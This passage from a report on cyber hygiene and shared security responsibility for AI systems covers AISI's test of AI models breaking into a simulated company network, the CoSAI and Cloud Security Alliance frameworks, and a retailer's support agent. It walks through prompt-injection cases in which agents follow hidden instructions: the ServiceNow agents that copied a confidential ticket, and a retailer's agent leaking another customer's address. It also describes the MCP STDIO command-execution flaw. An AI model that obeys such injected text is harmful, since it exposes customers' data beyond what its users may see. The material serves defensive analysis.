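- An error in the router's settings let the models pose as computers inside the network. They could therefore reach protected services without first breaking into the machines on the outside, as AISI had intended.
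- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials, because it worked badly on the simulated machines.
- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, so a member of the public who asked the same model for help would have had a harder time.
- The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own servers. Most real firms use cloud logins and cloud security tools, and they also have old, forgotten systems that Zero Energy lacked.

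The forgotten systems, by contrast, give an attacker more to work with. Zorz also notes that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could improve the models' results, and AISI describes its findings as a lower bound.

Another limit is that the patches on AISI's network were out of date, though the network followed many other best practices. The machines had only the patches available before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so they were at least two months behind. If any of the missing patches fixed serious flaws, as is likely over two months, a real company in that state would have failed the 14-day rule in Cyber Essentials. Whether newer patches would have stopped the models is unknown. The models worked out new techniques as they went, so patches might only have slowed them down.

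If the twelve runs were independent, twelve successes would mean, with 95% confidence, that the model's true success rate on Zero Energy's network was at least 78%. But because every run targeted that same network, the results are little evidence of how often the model would succeed against other companies' networks.

GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same network and never succeeded, so the router error alone did not make the task easy. The three models came out between July and November. The same defences that stopped a leading model from the summer failed completely against one from the autumn. Any figure for how well a baseline works, including the 92%, therefore applies only to particular attackers at a particular time.

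NCSC responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or its more demanding counterpart, the Cyber Assessment Framework. The agency did not take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It expects openly available models, which anyone can run with the safeguards removed, to reach similar ability during 2027.

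NCSC advises organisations to start by removing everything they can from the internet and patching the rest "within hours (rather than days)". They should then retire old internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and treat these systems as possibly compromised until they are retired. Finally, they should strengthen everything else with passkeys (a login method that resists phishing), tested backups and rehearsed incident plans. NCSC also considers any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

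The first part matches the two measures that Woods and Seymour found most effective. It is also stricter than NCSC's own certificate, Cyber Essentials, which allows 14 days to patch a serious flaw. A firm can pass Cyber Essentials in December 2026 while patching far more slowly than NCSC now recommends. The certificate doesn't require logs or backups either, although NCSC expects attacks like these to be detectable, and having no one to detect them was the biggest gap in Zero Energy.

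Detection helps only if it leads to a response. If an office is empty from 18:00 to 09:00, an attack that starts at closing time and takes the median 15.4 hours would finish at about 09:24, just after the first employees log in. The fastest run would finish before midnight. The retailer can respond overnight without a night shift, because software can automatically isolate a machine when its protection raises an alarm, provided someone has already decided which machines the shop can do without until morning.

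### How many organisations apply the basics

The controls can't prevent many losses if few organisations use them. The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, which Ipsos carried out among more than 2,000 businesses, found that only about 3% had Cyber Essentials and around 12% had heard of it. Even if the controls did cut claims by 92%, certifying 3% of businesses would reduce the national total by less than 3%.

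Although few firms hold certificates, most have some basic protection. In the same survey, 77% of businesses had up-to-date malware protection, 72% had firewalls and 68% restricted administrator rights. Harder routines were much less common, with 40% using two-factor login and only about a third having a policy of installing software updates within 14 days. This is discouraging because fast patching has better evidence behind it than firewalls and malware protection, but it takes continuing work, while they often come with a computer.

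The firms' answers are also self-reported. A manager who ticks "restricts administrator rights" may be thinking of the office computers, not the shared password for the website.

Breach surveys can also mislead readers about the effect of controls. In the 2025 survey, 74% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 43% of all businesses. Large businesses have more controls, but they also attract more attacks and their monitoring detects more of them, so their higher rate is not evidence that controls cause breaches.

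Organisations with more money and stricter rules also have gaps. NSA reports that teams testing and searching military and other sensitive networks still find default settings, poorly separated networks and inadequate monitoring. Federal agencies, which have binding patching deadlines, were among the victims in CISA's November alert. In Britain, NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes organisations' longstanding weaknesses to "tech on the cheap". Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, made a similar point when launching its annual report on 3 November, blaming vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long" rather than any new form of attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

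### Why small organisations lag

Some security work requires a fixed amount of time or money, and a small firm has fewer people to share it. Writing an incident plan takes about as long for a bakery with eight employees as for an office with eighty. The basic Cyber Essentials certificate is fairly cheap, at £320 plus tax for the smallest organisations in 2025. Replacing a till that no longer receives updates, or paying someone to work out which accounts have administrator rights, can easily cost more.

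Most small firms have no one whose job is security. The owner may leave it to an outside IT company and assume that the monthly fee covers patching, when the contract covers only repairs. In its alert, CISA asks organisations to send their logs to a separate monitored system and to practise collecting forensic evidence. That advice is reasonable for a hospital group, but a small firm such as a bakery usually has no one to carry it out.

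Patching within hours is unrealistic for a small firm if a person has to read each notice and install each fix. It is practical for phones, laptops and browsers that update automatically, and for cloud services that the supplier patches. A small firm can therefore patch faster by running fewer systems of its own. Firms with cloud email make fewer insurance claims, which is consistent with this, although those firms may also be more modern in other respects.

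Being small used to offer some protection, because a skilled attacker's time was worth more elsewhere. Cheap automated attacks weaken that protection. Suppose a break-in at the bakery has a 5% chance of bringing in a $5,000 ransom, for an expected return of $250. The attempt isn't worthwhile for a human attacker whose time costs $2,000, but it is with an AI agent that costs $168. That $168 figure, from Zero Energy, leaves out other expenses, such as collecting the ransom without being caught, and it applies to a model whose safeguards AISI had switched off. But the bakery's network is much easier to enter than Zero Energy, so attacking it should cost less.

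Martin reports that David Chismon, who co-wrote NCSC's November post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Small firms are likely to be affected most, since they have the fewest people to do the work manually.

### What nobody has measured about AI systems

The most commonly cited figure on hygiene and AI comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which studied 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Of these, 13% had a security incident involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls on AI. The Ponemon Institute carried out the research, and IBM, which sells security and AI products, sponsored it.

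The 97% figure does not prove that missing access controls cause AI breaches, because the numbers are small and the comparison is incomplete. Only 78 of the 600 organisations (13%) had an AI incident, and about 76 of those lacked the controls. A researcher would also need to know how many organisations without an AI incident lacked them. If that share were also 97%, the controls would have made no visible difference. It may well have been high in 2025, when many firms had only just started to connect models to their data.

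The survey is better evidence about adoption. IBM also reported that 63% of the organisations either had no policy for governing AI or were still writing one. An organisation can have a policy without enforcing it, so the share that limits what each agent can read is probably lower than the share that has a policy.

Tests of models don't fill the gap in evidence on how well basic hygiene works. The Gray Swan competition measured how often attackers could fool a model, not how much they could take from a company that had restricted its agent's access. Mellafe Zuvic's test of ScopeGate came closer to measuring the effect of hygiene, but used only a mock merchant. Zero Energy measured how well an ordinary network resists an AI attacker, but that network had no customer-service agent to trick.

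A useful study would not be very hard to run. Researchers could build two copies of an agent like the retailer's, one with access to the whole database and one that can read only the signed-in customer's record, and invite the same people to attack both. They would count both the successful attacks and the records each attacker obtained. Insurers could also gather evidence from real customers, though more slowly. They could add questions to their forms, such as whether each agent has its own identity and who can switch it off, and compare the answers with later claims.

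Until someone does this, the case for applying the basics to AI rests on reasoning and individual incidents. The reasoning is strong for limits that a database enforces, and the retailer can confirm those in its own tests without waiting for a national survey. The reasoning is much weaker for measures that depend on people, such as reading conversations every week or having a person approve refunds, because nobody knows how often a tired reviewer would catch one bad request among forty.

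## Dividing responsibility among developers, platforms and deployers

The retailer can test the limits in its own database, but it relies on other companies to patch the hosting software, train the model and maintain the ticketing server. Any of these jobs will go undone if each company thinks another is doing it.

Cloud providers and their customers had to settle who was responsible for security before language models were offered as a service. They did so through the shared responsibility model, a published division of security duties between them.

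### The cloud model

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* distinguishes security "of" the cloud, which is Amazon's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that runs its services. Customers protect their data, choose their settings and decide who gets access. The exact line depends on what the customer rents:

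- **Infrastructure as a service (IaaS)** is a rented computer. The customer updates the operating system and everything installed on it, and sets up the firewall.
- **Platform as a service (PaaS)** is a managed component that customers build on, such as a database. The provider patches the operating system, and the customer handles encryption options and permissions.
- **Software as a service (SaaS)** is a finished application, such as web email. The provider runs almost all of it.

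Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* lists four duties that customers keep under every type of service: securing their data, devices and accounts, and managing access.

When responsibility for a control is shared, each side usually does a different part of the work. AWS counts patching as a shared control, but it patches its own infrastructure while customers patch their own operating systems and applications. A customer who sees patching listed as shared and assumes the provider handles it will leave its servers unpatched.

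### The first versions for AI

Manral (2023) gave an early version for AI in *Generative AI*, an article for an industry body, the Cloud Security Alliance. Manral kept the three types of service. A firm that rents only computing power chooses a model, trains it further on its own data and is responsible for where both came from. A firm that calls a hosted model, as the retailer does, relies on the provider to secure the model and its training data. The firm and the provider split the work of filtering prompts, and the firm adds the information about its own users. A firm that buys a finished application does not handle the model.

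Two of Manral's assignments look wrong, because a division of duties works only if each party can do the jobs it is given. Under IaaS, Manral makes the customer responsible for securing the physical infrastructure, even though the provider supplies it and AWS's model makes the provider responsible. Under SaaS, Manral gives the customer application security and much of the prompt filtering, but the customer usually can't change the application's code.

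Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The platform layer contains the model, the infrastructure and a safety system that filters harmful inputs and outputs. The application layer contains the program built around the model, with its plug-ins and data connections. The usage layer covers people, accounts, devices and policies. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. Microsoft advises firms to start with finished products such as its own Copilot, and to build custom models only if they have deep expertise. This is good advice for a small firm, and it also helps Microsoft sell Copilot.

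Prompt injection is hard to assign to a single layer. Microsoft places a filter against malicious input in the platform layer, but on its general page about cloud responsibility it makes customers accountable for "mitigating prompt injection risks". The two can be consistent if the platform filters messages and the customer limits what a successful attack can reach. A customer who reads only about the filter could easily overlook their own responsibility.

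ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, compares the model's developer to a car manufacturer, the platform to a dealership and the customer to the driver. The comparison explains why a platform has to pass the developer's terms on to its own customers. It works less well when ISACA asks end users to check the model's output. An analyst can check a draft report, but a shopper who asks the retailer's AI agent about returns has little to check the answer against.

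### Why the division depends on the basics

To divide responsibility, the parties need an inventory and a baseline, both of which come from cyber hygiene. The inventory lists the components that need owners, and the baseline establishes what each party can assume about the others.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) includes a playbook for organisations. In the first week, an organisation lists all its current and planned AI systems, works out which role each vendor plays, and looks for components with no clear owner. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) likewise tells customers to list their AI suppliers, including the suppliers of tools that employees bought for themselves. It also tells every party in the supply chain to set a security baseline.

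A baseline would save the retailer work. The retailer's system has eight main parts, from the model weights to the hosting software, and the common baselines cover nine practices, so there are 72 possible questions about who carries out a given practice for a given part. Some do not apply, such as who sets up a second login factor for a returns policy, but dozens remain. If the platform provider can show that its hosting software meets a named baseline, it answers several of them at once. The retailer would still have to ask about anything the baseline omits, such as logs and backups if the baseline is Cyber Essentials.

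An incomplete inventory makes the division of responsibility misleading. If the retailer's engineers forget to list their MLflow server, the responsibility table will look complete because every row has an owner, but nobody will be assigned to patch MLflow.

There are some objections to treating hygiene as the foundation. Someone has to be put in charge of the inventory before it exists, so at least one responsibility must be assigned before the first control is in place. The inventory also doesn't have to be complete. The retailer can hold the platform provider accountable for all the code libraries it uses without knowing which ones they are. The retailer mainly needs to know where one company's work ends and another's begins. The baselines also leave the parties to assign AI-specific jobs, such as testing a model against prompt injection, one by one.

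Nobody has properly tested whether a clear division of responsibility reduces losses. CoSAI claims that clear accountability "eliminates finger-pointing during incidents" but doesn't compare organisations with and without it. It is plausible that clear accountability at least helps firms respond faster. But patching software quickly probably protects a firm more than having an excellent responsibility table.

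### CoSAI's five layers and eight roles

CoSAI approved its framework on 26 May 2026. The framework's contributors and reviewers include people from Google, Amazon, Meta, Anthropic, Cisco and Intel. Several of these companies sell models or platforms, so they could benefit from pushing duties onto customers. The framework may do this in places, but it also makes developers accountable for a model's weakness to prompt injection.

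The framework divides an AI system into five layers:

1. **AI Business and Usage** covers the organisation's rules for AI, staff training and compliance with the regulations of its industry.
2. **AI Information** covers data, access to it, and shadow AI.
3. **AI Application** covers the program built on the model, including its tools and safety checks.
4. **AI Platform** covers the services that host and run models and agents.
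5. **AI Model Provider** covers the model's training data, development, testing and documentation.

Requirements pass down from the top. If a regulator requires a hospital to document every change to a diagnostic tool, the hospital needs its application developer to report changes, and the application developer needs the platform and the model's developer to do the same. Microsoft's three layers have no separate layer for the hospital's regulations or the model developer's training data, and CoSAI added layers to cover both.

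CoSAI also defines eight roles. It calls the developer the "model provider".

| CoSAI role | Main duties | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train and test the model, document its weaknesses, disclose flaws | The developer |
| Data provider | Check data quality and track where data came from | The developer's data suppliers; the retailer for its tickets and returns policy |
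| AI platform provider | Secure the infrastructure, supply access tools, report incidents | The platform provider |
| AI model serving | Run the model in isolation, check model files and outputs | The platform provider |
| Agentic platform and framework provider | Supply secure software for running agents and calling tools | The platform provider |
| Application developer | Check inputs, filter outputs, control users' access | The retailer's engineers |
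| AI system governance | Set rules, track risks, plan for incidents | The retailer's managers |
| AI system users | Follow the rules and report problems | Support staff and customers |

One company can have several roles, as the platform provider does here. The ticketing vendor doesn't fit any of them well, because its MCP server can change what the agent can do, but it supplies neither a model nor a platform for agents. The users' duties also depend on good faith, so the retailer can't rely on those duties when the user is an attacker.

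### The table by type of service

CoSAI extends the three cloud service types with a fourth, "Agent-PaaS", for platforms on which customers build agents. The customer's share of each layer is:

| Layer | SaaS | PaaS | Agent-PaaS | IaaS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Shared | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| AI Information | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer |
| AI Application | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer |
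| AI Platform | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer |
| AI Model Provider | Not applicable | Evaluates models | Shared | Customer |

The customer's duties grow from left to right, as in the cloud model. The provider's half of the table is much less useful, because CoSAI marks every layer "provider-managed" under every type of service. For IaaS, this makes the customer and the provider each fully responsible for every layer.

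More detailed tables in the framework's appendix clear up some of the confusion. Under IaaS, the customer handles the operating system, the software that runs the model, the filters and the monitoring, while the provider supplies computing power, storage and networks. On an agent platform, the customer defines the agent's tasks and limits, selects its tools and decides when a person should step in. The provider supplies the software that coordinates the agent, the connections to tools and a way to interrupt the agent.

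The retailer's system is closest to Agent-PaaS. The retailer is solely responsible for the business layer and shares responsibility for the other four. It can learn little about its own share from this division until it breaks those four layers into smaller components.

### One accountable party for each component

CoSAI's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, the one that must answer for it even if others do the work. CoSAI calls a party that does the work "responsible". Others may support it or have no involvement. CoSAI's matrix for the information layer assigns these terms as follows:

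| Component | Model provider | Cloud or platform provider | Agentic provider | Application developer | End user or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User training and accountability | Support | Support | Support | Responsible | **Accountable** |
| Usage policy and administrative controls | Not involved | Support | Support | Responsible | **Accountable** |
| Identity and access management | Not involved | Responsible | Support | Support | **Accountable** |
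| Content filtering and moderation | **Accountable** | Support | Support | Support | Responsible |

The access row illustrates the difference. The platform provider runs the system that checks logins, but the retailer is responsible for who has an account. If a former employee can still log in because nobody closed the account, the retailer is at fault, not the platform provider.

Making one party accountable for each security task works best when the tasks are small. "Patching" is too broad to have one accountable party, but "patching the hosting software" and "patching a retailer's own code" can each have one.

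The filtering row is harder to defend because it makes the developer accountable for content filtering and the deployer responsible for doing it. A developer could therefore have to answer for a filter that a customer configured badly. In the application layer, CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for "application safety systems", which could easily include the same filter. The retailer can avoid the overlap by listing each filter separately and making whoever can change a filter accountable for it.

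### Accountability and autonomy

CoSAI defines six levels of autonomy for agents, adapted from a scale for self-driving cars. As an agent gains autonomy, accountability for its behaviour moves from its users to the companies that built it.

| Level | What a person does | CoSAI's example | Who is accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: no automation | Does all the work, using information from the system | Search | End user or organisation |
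| L1: human-initiated | Starts each action | Code completion | End user or organisation |
| L2: human-approved | Approves the agent's plans | Document drafting | Application developer |
| L3: human-supervised | Actively monitors the agent | Automated testing | Application developer |
| L4: human-on-loop | Handles exceptions | Scheduled reports | Application developer and agentic provider |
| L5: full autonomy | Reviews the results afterwards | Research agents | Application developer and agentic provider |

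At L4 and L5 the deployer is still accountable for setting the agent's limits and deciding when a person must step in. CoSAI (2026) gives the example of a financial firm whose agent negotiates contracts with suppliers. The platform provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's reasoning, the application developer for the guardrails on what the agent can agree to, and the firm for the business rules behind those guardrails.

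The retailer's agent is at L4 because it sends replies and closes cases without approval, and staff read only a sample of conversations. For the week after the wrong refunds in January, a staff member approved each refund, so the agent was at L2 for refunds and L4 for everything else. The retailer should therefore record a level for each kind of action.

CoSAI calls for more testing at higher levels. It asks for override controls to be tested quarterly at L2 and L3, and for the off switch to be tested monthly or after each deployment at L4 and L5. Its sample timetable allows one minute to pause an agent that has breached a policy. The retailer's head of customer support took about nine minutes to turn off the refund tool, so the retailer would need an automatic switch to meet that target.

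A deployer that removes human approval makes its agent riskier, yet this scheme shifts some of the deployer's accountability to other companies. The retailer gains little because it is its own application developer, but a firm that bought a ready-made agent and turned off the approval step could gain more. It would be fairer to keep the deployer accountable for any autonomy it chose to add.

### The chatbot case

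CoSAI illustrates its framework with a customer-facing chatbot connected to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the chatbot's guardrails, and the chatbot exposes customers' personal information. In the usual argument afterwards, the developer blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer and the application team blames the model. CoSAI instead gives each party something to answer for:

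- **The model's developer** answers for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- **The platform provider** answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as the separation between its customers, that limit how far the damage spreads.
- **The application developer** answers for the guardrails, the checks on input and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
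- **The deployer** answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot can access and having a plan for incidents.

Suppose a signed-in customer of the retailer hides an instruction in a message, and the agent replies with a neighbour's address. The logs show that the model followed the instruction and that the look-up tool accepted the neighbour's customer number. No data leaked to or from the platform's other customers, so the platform provider did keep its customers' data separate. The retailer's engineers should have built a tool that returned only the signed-in customer's record. If nobody had decided which addresses the agent could read, the retailer's managers also failed.

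The retailer therefore fills two of the four roles, and it also has the quickest remedy. An engineer could fix the look-up tool that day, while the developer might need months to release a more robust model.

The developer's duty is much harder to judge than the retailer's. A look-up tool either accepts another customer's number or it doesn't, but every current model is vulnerable to some attacks. CoSAI doesn't define how vulnerable is too vulnerable, so a developer could honestly report that its model is easy to attack and argue that it had met its duty. A stated test, such as a maximum success rate on an agreed set of attacks, would make the duty more meaningful, although attackers would shift to methods the test left out.

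### Owners for the retailer's basic controls

Applying the rule of one accountable party to the retailer's basic controls might give this table:

| Control | Accountable party | What others do |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Retailer: head of customer support | Developer and platform provider supply version details |
| Patching the hosting software | Platform provider | Retailer asks for evidence |
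| Patching the ticketing server | Ticketing vendor | Retailer checks daily for changed tools |
| Patching the retailer's code and MLflow server | Retailer: lead engineer | Outside projects release fixes |
| Choosing and testing the model version | Retailer: lead engineer | Developer releases new versions; platform provider keeps old ones available |
| Staff logins with a second factor | Retailer: IT manager | Platform provider supplies the login system |
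| The agent's access to customer records | Retailer: lead engineer | Head of customer support decides what the agent needs |
| The agent's settings and network limits | Retailer: lead engineer | Platform provider supplies safe defaults |
| The platform's filters | Platform provider | Retailer runs test messages every morning |
| The text of the returns policy | Retailer: head of marketing | Support staff report mistakes |
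| The agent's copy of the policy, and its backups | Retailer: lead engineer | Head of marketing corrects the original |
| Records of tool calls | Retailer: lead engineer | Ticketing vendor keeps its own records |
| Conversation history | Platform provider | Retailer exports what it needs |
| Turning the agent off | Retailer: head of customer support | Lead engineer cancels the agent's keys |

The retailer is accountable for ten of the 14 rows, even though it rents the model and the platform. The developer is accountable for none, because its main duties, such as filtering training data and disclosing flaws in the model, are outside the ordinary baselines. (It has to patch and protect its own computers too, but that belongs in its own table.)

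The lead engineer is responsible for six rows in the table, a weakness the retailer might not have noticed without it. The retailer needs a deputy who can also do that work.

The table also shows who was accountable for the wrong refunds in January. The head of marketing was accountable for the missing sentence, and the lead engineer for letting the page into the index unchecked and for a refund tool that never checked the warehouse's records. The platform's software worked as intended, so the retailer has no good reason to ask the platform provider to reimburse the £630.

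### Weak points in the framework

CoSAI doesn't always follow its own rule. Its table of required evidence names two accountable parties for three of the five layers:

- the deployer and the developer for information
- the application developer and the agentic provider for applications
- the platform provider and the developer for platforms

A layer contains many components, and each could still have one accountable party. But the table doesn't divide the documents between the two parties it names. If the retailer asks for the filter settings, which are among the platform layer's documents, the platform provider and the developer could each refer the retailer to the other.

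Another matrix assigns responsibility for each kind of prompt. For PaaS, the customer is responsible for its standing instructions and for what its users type, the agentic provider for the prompts that plan tasks and call tools, and the developer for built-in safety prompts. Responsibility for retrieved documents is "shared", so the retailer and its platform provider would both be responsible for the returns policy, even though only the retailer can edit it.

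Shared accountability is most troubling for agents at L4 and L5, which act with the least human supervision. Suppose the warehouse sentence had still been in the policy in January and the agent had ignored it. The retailer, as application developer, and the platform provider, as agentic provider, would share accountability for the agent's behaviour, but the developer that trained the model would not. CoSAI could solve much of this by splitting "behaviour" into parts. The application developer could answer for choosing the limits, the agentic provider for enforcing them, and the model's developer for how reliably the model follows clear instructions.

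CoSAI's treatment of shadow AI is also odd. When employees use outside services such as ChatGPT, CoSAI makes the provider accountable for data governance and the employer responsible for the work. If a marketing employee pastes a customer list into a free chatbot, the provider should protect what it receives, but it can't know that the employee had no permission to share the list. Microsoft's rule that customers always keep responsibility for their own data makes more sense here.

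Finally, CoSAI's framework is voluntary, so it sets no consequences for a party that fails in its duties and leaves penalties and compensation to laws, contracts and company policy. But the retailer can list the platform provider as responsible in a table that the provider has never seen or agreed to.

The playbook also takes a lot of work. CoSAI sets aside 30 days for planning, 90 for implementing the framework and a year for making it routine, with a committee that has a separate lead for each layer. A bank could manage that, but the retailer would do better with its one-page table. A bakery that uses a ready-made chatbot could probably list its duties in a few lines.

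### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance released version 1.1 of a more detailed alternative, the AI Controls Matrix, in June 2026. The matrix assigns a list of controls to roles, whereas CoSAI starts with components and identifies who is accountable for each. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports 247 control objectives in 18 domains, including 13 for model security. The matrix includes all of the Alliance's existing cloud controls, so a firm that already uses those doesn't have to start again.

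The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles: model provider, cloud service provider, orchestrated service provider (which supplies platforms that connect and manage models), application provider and AI customer. The retailer is both an application provider and an AI customer. The material packaged with the controls is more important than their number, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). That material includes separate instructions for each role, guidance for auditors and 320 assessment questions.

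This material fills some of the gaps in CoSAI's framework. The Cloud Security Alliance tells customers to:

- name an owner for each control that falls to them
- ask suppliers for a bill of materials, and for a new one after major changes
- keep evidence that suppliers' fixes arrived within the agreed time
- restrict or replace suppliers that fail to meet the agreed standards

The last of these gives customers a consequence to apply, although the supplier has to care about losing the customer.

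The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) calls for independent assessments of developers at least once a year. Customers should read the results, but the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* instructs auditors to confirm that a customer doesn't rely solely on them. An audit of the developer could find nothing wrong even if the retailer's database key gave access to every record.

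A customer can also use the matrix to find what another standard leaves uncovered. Bregkou reports that criteria for AI cloud services from Germany's federal cyber security office fully match 85% of the matrix's controls. NIST's AI risk guidance fully matches only 7%, and 45% of the controls have no counterpart in it. NIST wrote a guide to managing risk, so these gaps aren't a fault. But if a platform provider follows only NIST's AI guidance, the retailer learns little from that about the provider's key management or its plans for an outage.

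The matrix has 247 controls, more than four times as many as the CIS list of essential safeguards, and much of its guidance repeats the same general instructions for every role. Its guidance on shared responsibility is also confusing. The Cloud Security Alliance uses "SSRM" to mean "Shared Security Responsibility Model" in one control, but "Supply Chain Security Risk Management" in the instructions below it. A firm that followed those instructions could write a policy on supplier risk without deciding who is responsible for patching each part of the system.

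The two documents work reasonably well together. The retailer could use CoSAI's rule to write its table and the Alliance's questions to find missing rows. Britain's voluntary code for AI security also divides duties by role, so the retailer could check its table against that too. It would then have to send the table to the platform provider and the ticketing vendor and ask whether they accept the rows assigned to them.

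## Disputes over responsibility, and how contracts and incentives settle them

The platform provider may not accept every job the retailer's table assigns to it. Even if it does, the table only lists who does each job. Who pays when a job goes wrong depends mostly on the contract, which the larger company usually writes.

### Should the provider or the deployer answer?

In November 2023, Britain's NCSC, America's CISA and 21 other agencies, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), published joint guidelines for secure AI development. The agencies want providers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain, because users typically can't see the risks well enough to judge or fix them. They say providers should build in protections, make the safest setting the default and warn customers about any remaining risks. *CISA, UK NCSC,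 and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, interprets this as placing primary responsibility on developers rather than users.

The retailer's situation supports that view. However careful its engineers are, they can't inspect the model's training data or retrain the model. If the developer fixes a weakness, every customer benefits at once.

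The opposing view is that deployers should be responsible, because the damage depends mostly on what they let their agents read. Two shops could rent the same model with very different amounts at risk, and the developer usually wouldn't know which shop had more to lose. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, hold customers responsible for what OpenAI's agents do because customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give the agents.

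The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is most convincing about the model and the other about access. The 2023 guidelines also count the retailer as a provider, because they define a provider as any organisation that puts an AI system into service under its own name. The argument for making providers responsible applies to the retailer too, since a shopper knows even less about the support agent than the retailer knows about the model.

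The harder disputes concern weaknesses that either side could reduce, such as unsafe default settings.

### The dispute over MCP's design

MCP has a connection method called STDIO for tools that run on the same computer as the agent's software. The software runs a command to start the tool, and the two programs then exchange text. An outsider who can change the settings that contain the command can make the computer run a program of their choice.

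In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that Anthropic's official software kits for MCP ran such commands without checking them. The researchers ran their own commands on six live commercial platforms, and their reports led to ten CVEs. They wanted Anthropic to restrict the kits, for example to a list of permitted commands. By OX Security's account, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected" and said that developers who used the kits were responsible for checking input.

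Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains the thinking behind this. A local tool can already run any code it likes once someone has started it, so the kit doesn't try to protect the tool and the agent's software from each other. A firm that wants to run a tool with fewer rights has to enforce the separation itself. (Anthropic no longer owns the standard. According to Tom's Hardware, it donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025.)

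Anthropic has a reasonable point. This feature exists to start programs, and the kit has no way to check whether a command came from the firm's engineer or from a stranger. The product's developer can check this and should keep strangers' text out of the settings.

The case for a shared fix is also good, because fixing products one at a time was slow. Of the ten affected products in OX Security's disclosure, three had a patch and six had only been reported. But OX Security goes too far in claiming that a change to the kits would have protected millions of users instantly. Products would first have had to adopt the new kit, and one of the ten flaws bypassed the kind of command list that OX Security recommends. A sensible compromise would be to restrict commands by default and let engineers lift the restriction when necessary.

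The retailer's agent reaches the ticketing vendor's server over the network, so this flaw doesn't affect that connection. An engineer who tries a local MCP tool on an office laptop could still be exposed.

### Unsafe defaults at ServiceNow

A dispute from 2025 is closer to the retailer's situation. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested AI agents in ServiceNow, a widely used system for handling support tickets:

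1. A user with few rights opened a ticket and hid an instruction in its description.
2. An administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket.
3. The agent followed the instruction and recruited a more powerful agent to help.
4. The second agent used the administrator's rights to copy a confidential ticket into the first user's ticket, where that user could read it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The attack depended on default settings that let agents find and recruit each other. ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were working as intended. It then updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly, as The Hacker News (2025) also reported.

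Customers can prevent the attack by putting agents in separate teams and requiring a person to approve powerful actions. But Costello found that most administrators don't realise what is happening in the background. The argument for making deployers responsible depends on them having chosen what their agents can reach, but ServiceNow's defaults had made much of that choice for them. ServiceNow could have turned the feature off by default with little downside, since customers who wanted it could turn it on.

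### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a rule from the economics of accident law: liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties could each reduce it, any party that bears none of the loss will invest too little. A firm that looks only at its own costs will make a fix when:

*cost of the fix < firm's share of the loss × loss prevented*

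Suppose a £3,000 fix would prevent £10,000 of expected losses. A firm that bears the whole loss will pay for the fix, but a firm that bears a tenth of it won't, because it would save only £1,000. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that deploy AI agents. These companies check their agents' work less as their share of the losses falls, and stop checking if they bear none.

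*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of one AI developer selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The developer's safety training helps every agency, but its fees don't capture the full benefit, so it may invest too little. Each agency's own training helps only that agency, and competition pushes the agencies to invest more than would be best for the industry's total profit.

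Suppose a round of training costs the developer £1 million and saves 40,000 customers £50 each, or £2 million in total. If the developer can recover only 40% of that benefit through higher fees, it earns £800,000 and loses £200,000, even though the training was worth twice its cost. No customer would pay for the training alone, because each saves only £50.

Making the developer liable might not change much. Tsoy's model gives similar results in that case, perhaps because the developer can pass the cost on in its fees. The model covers everyday errors, such as bad advice about a cancelled booking, but not attackers who adapt to each improvement.

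The rule gives different answers for three of the duties in the retailer's system:

| Duty | Who can do it most cheaply | Who bears most of the loss if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit which records the agent can read | Retailer, with a few days of an engineer's time | Retailer, and the customers whose details leak |
| Train the model to resist hidden instructions | Developer, once for all its customers | Deployers and their customers |
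| Announce changes to the model | Developer or platform provider, with one email | Deployers whose systems stop working |

The retailer has a fairly good incentive to limit access, although it may still spend too little because its customers bear part of the harm. The incentives are weaker for the other two duties, because the companies that could carry them out cheaply lose little if they don't. If 10,000 customers each spend two hours working out why their agents have changed, they waste 20,000 hours that an email could have saved.

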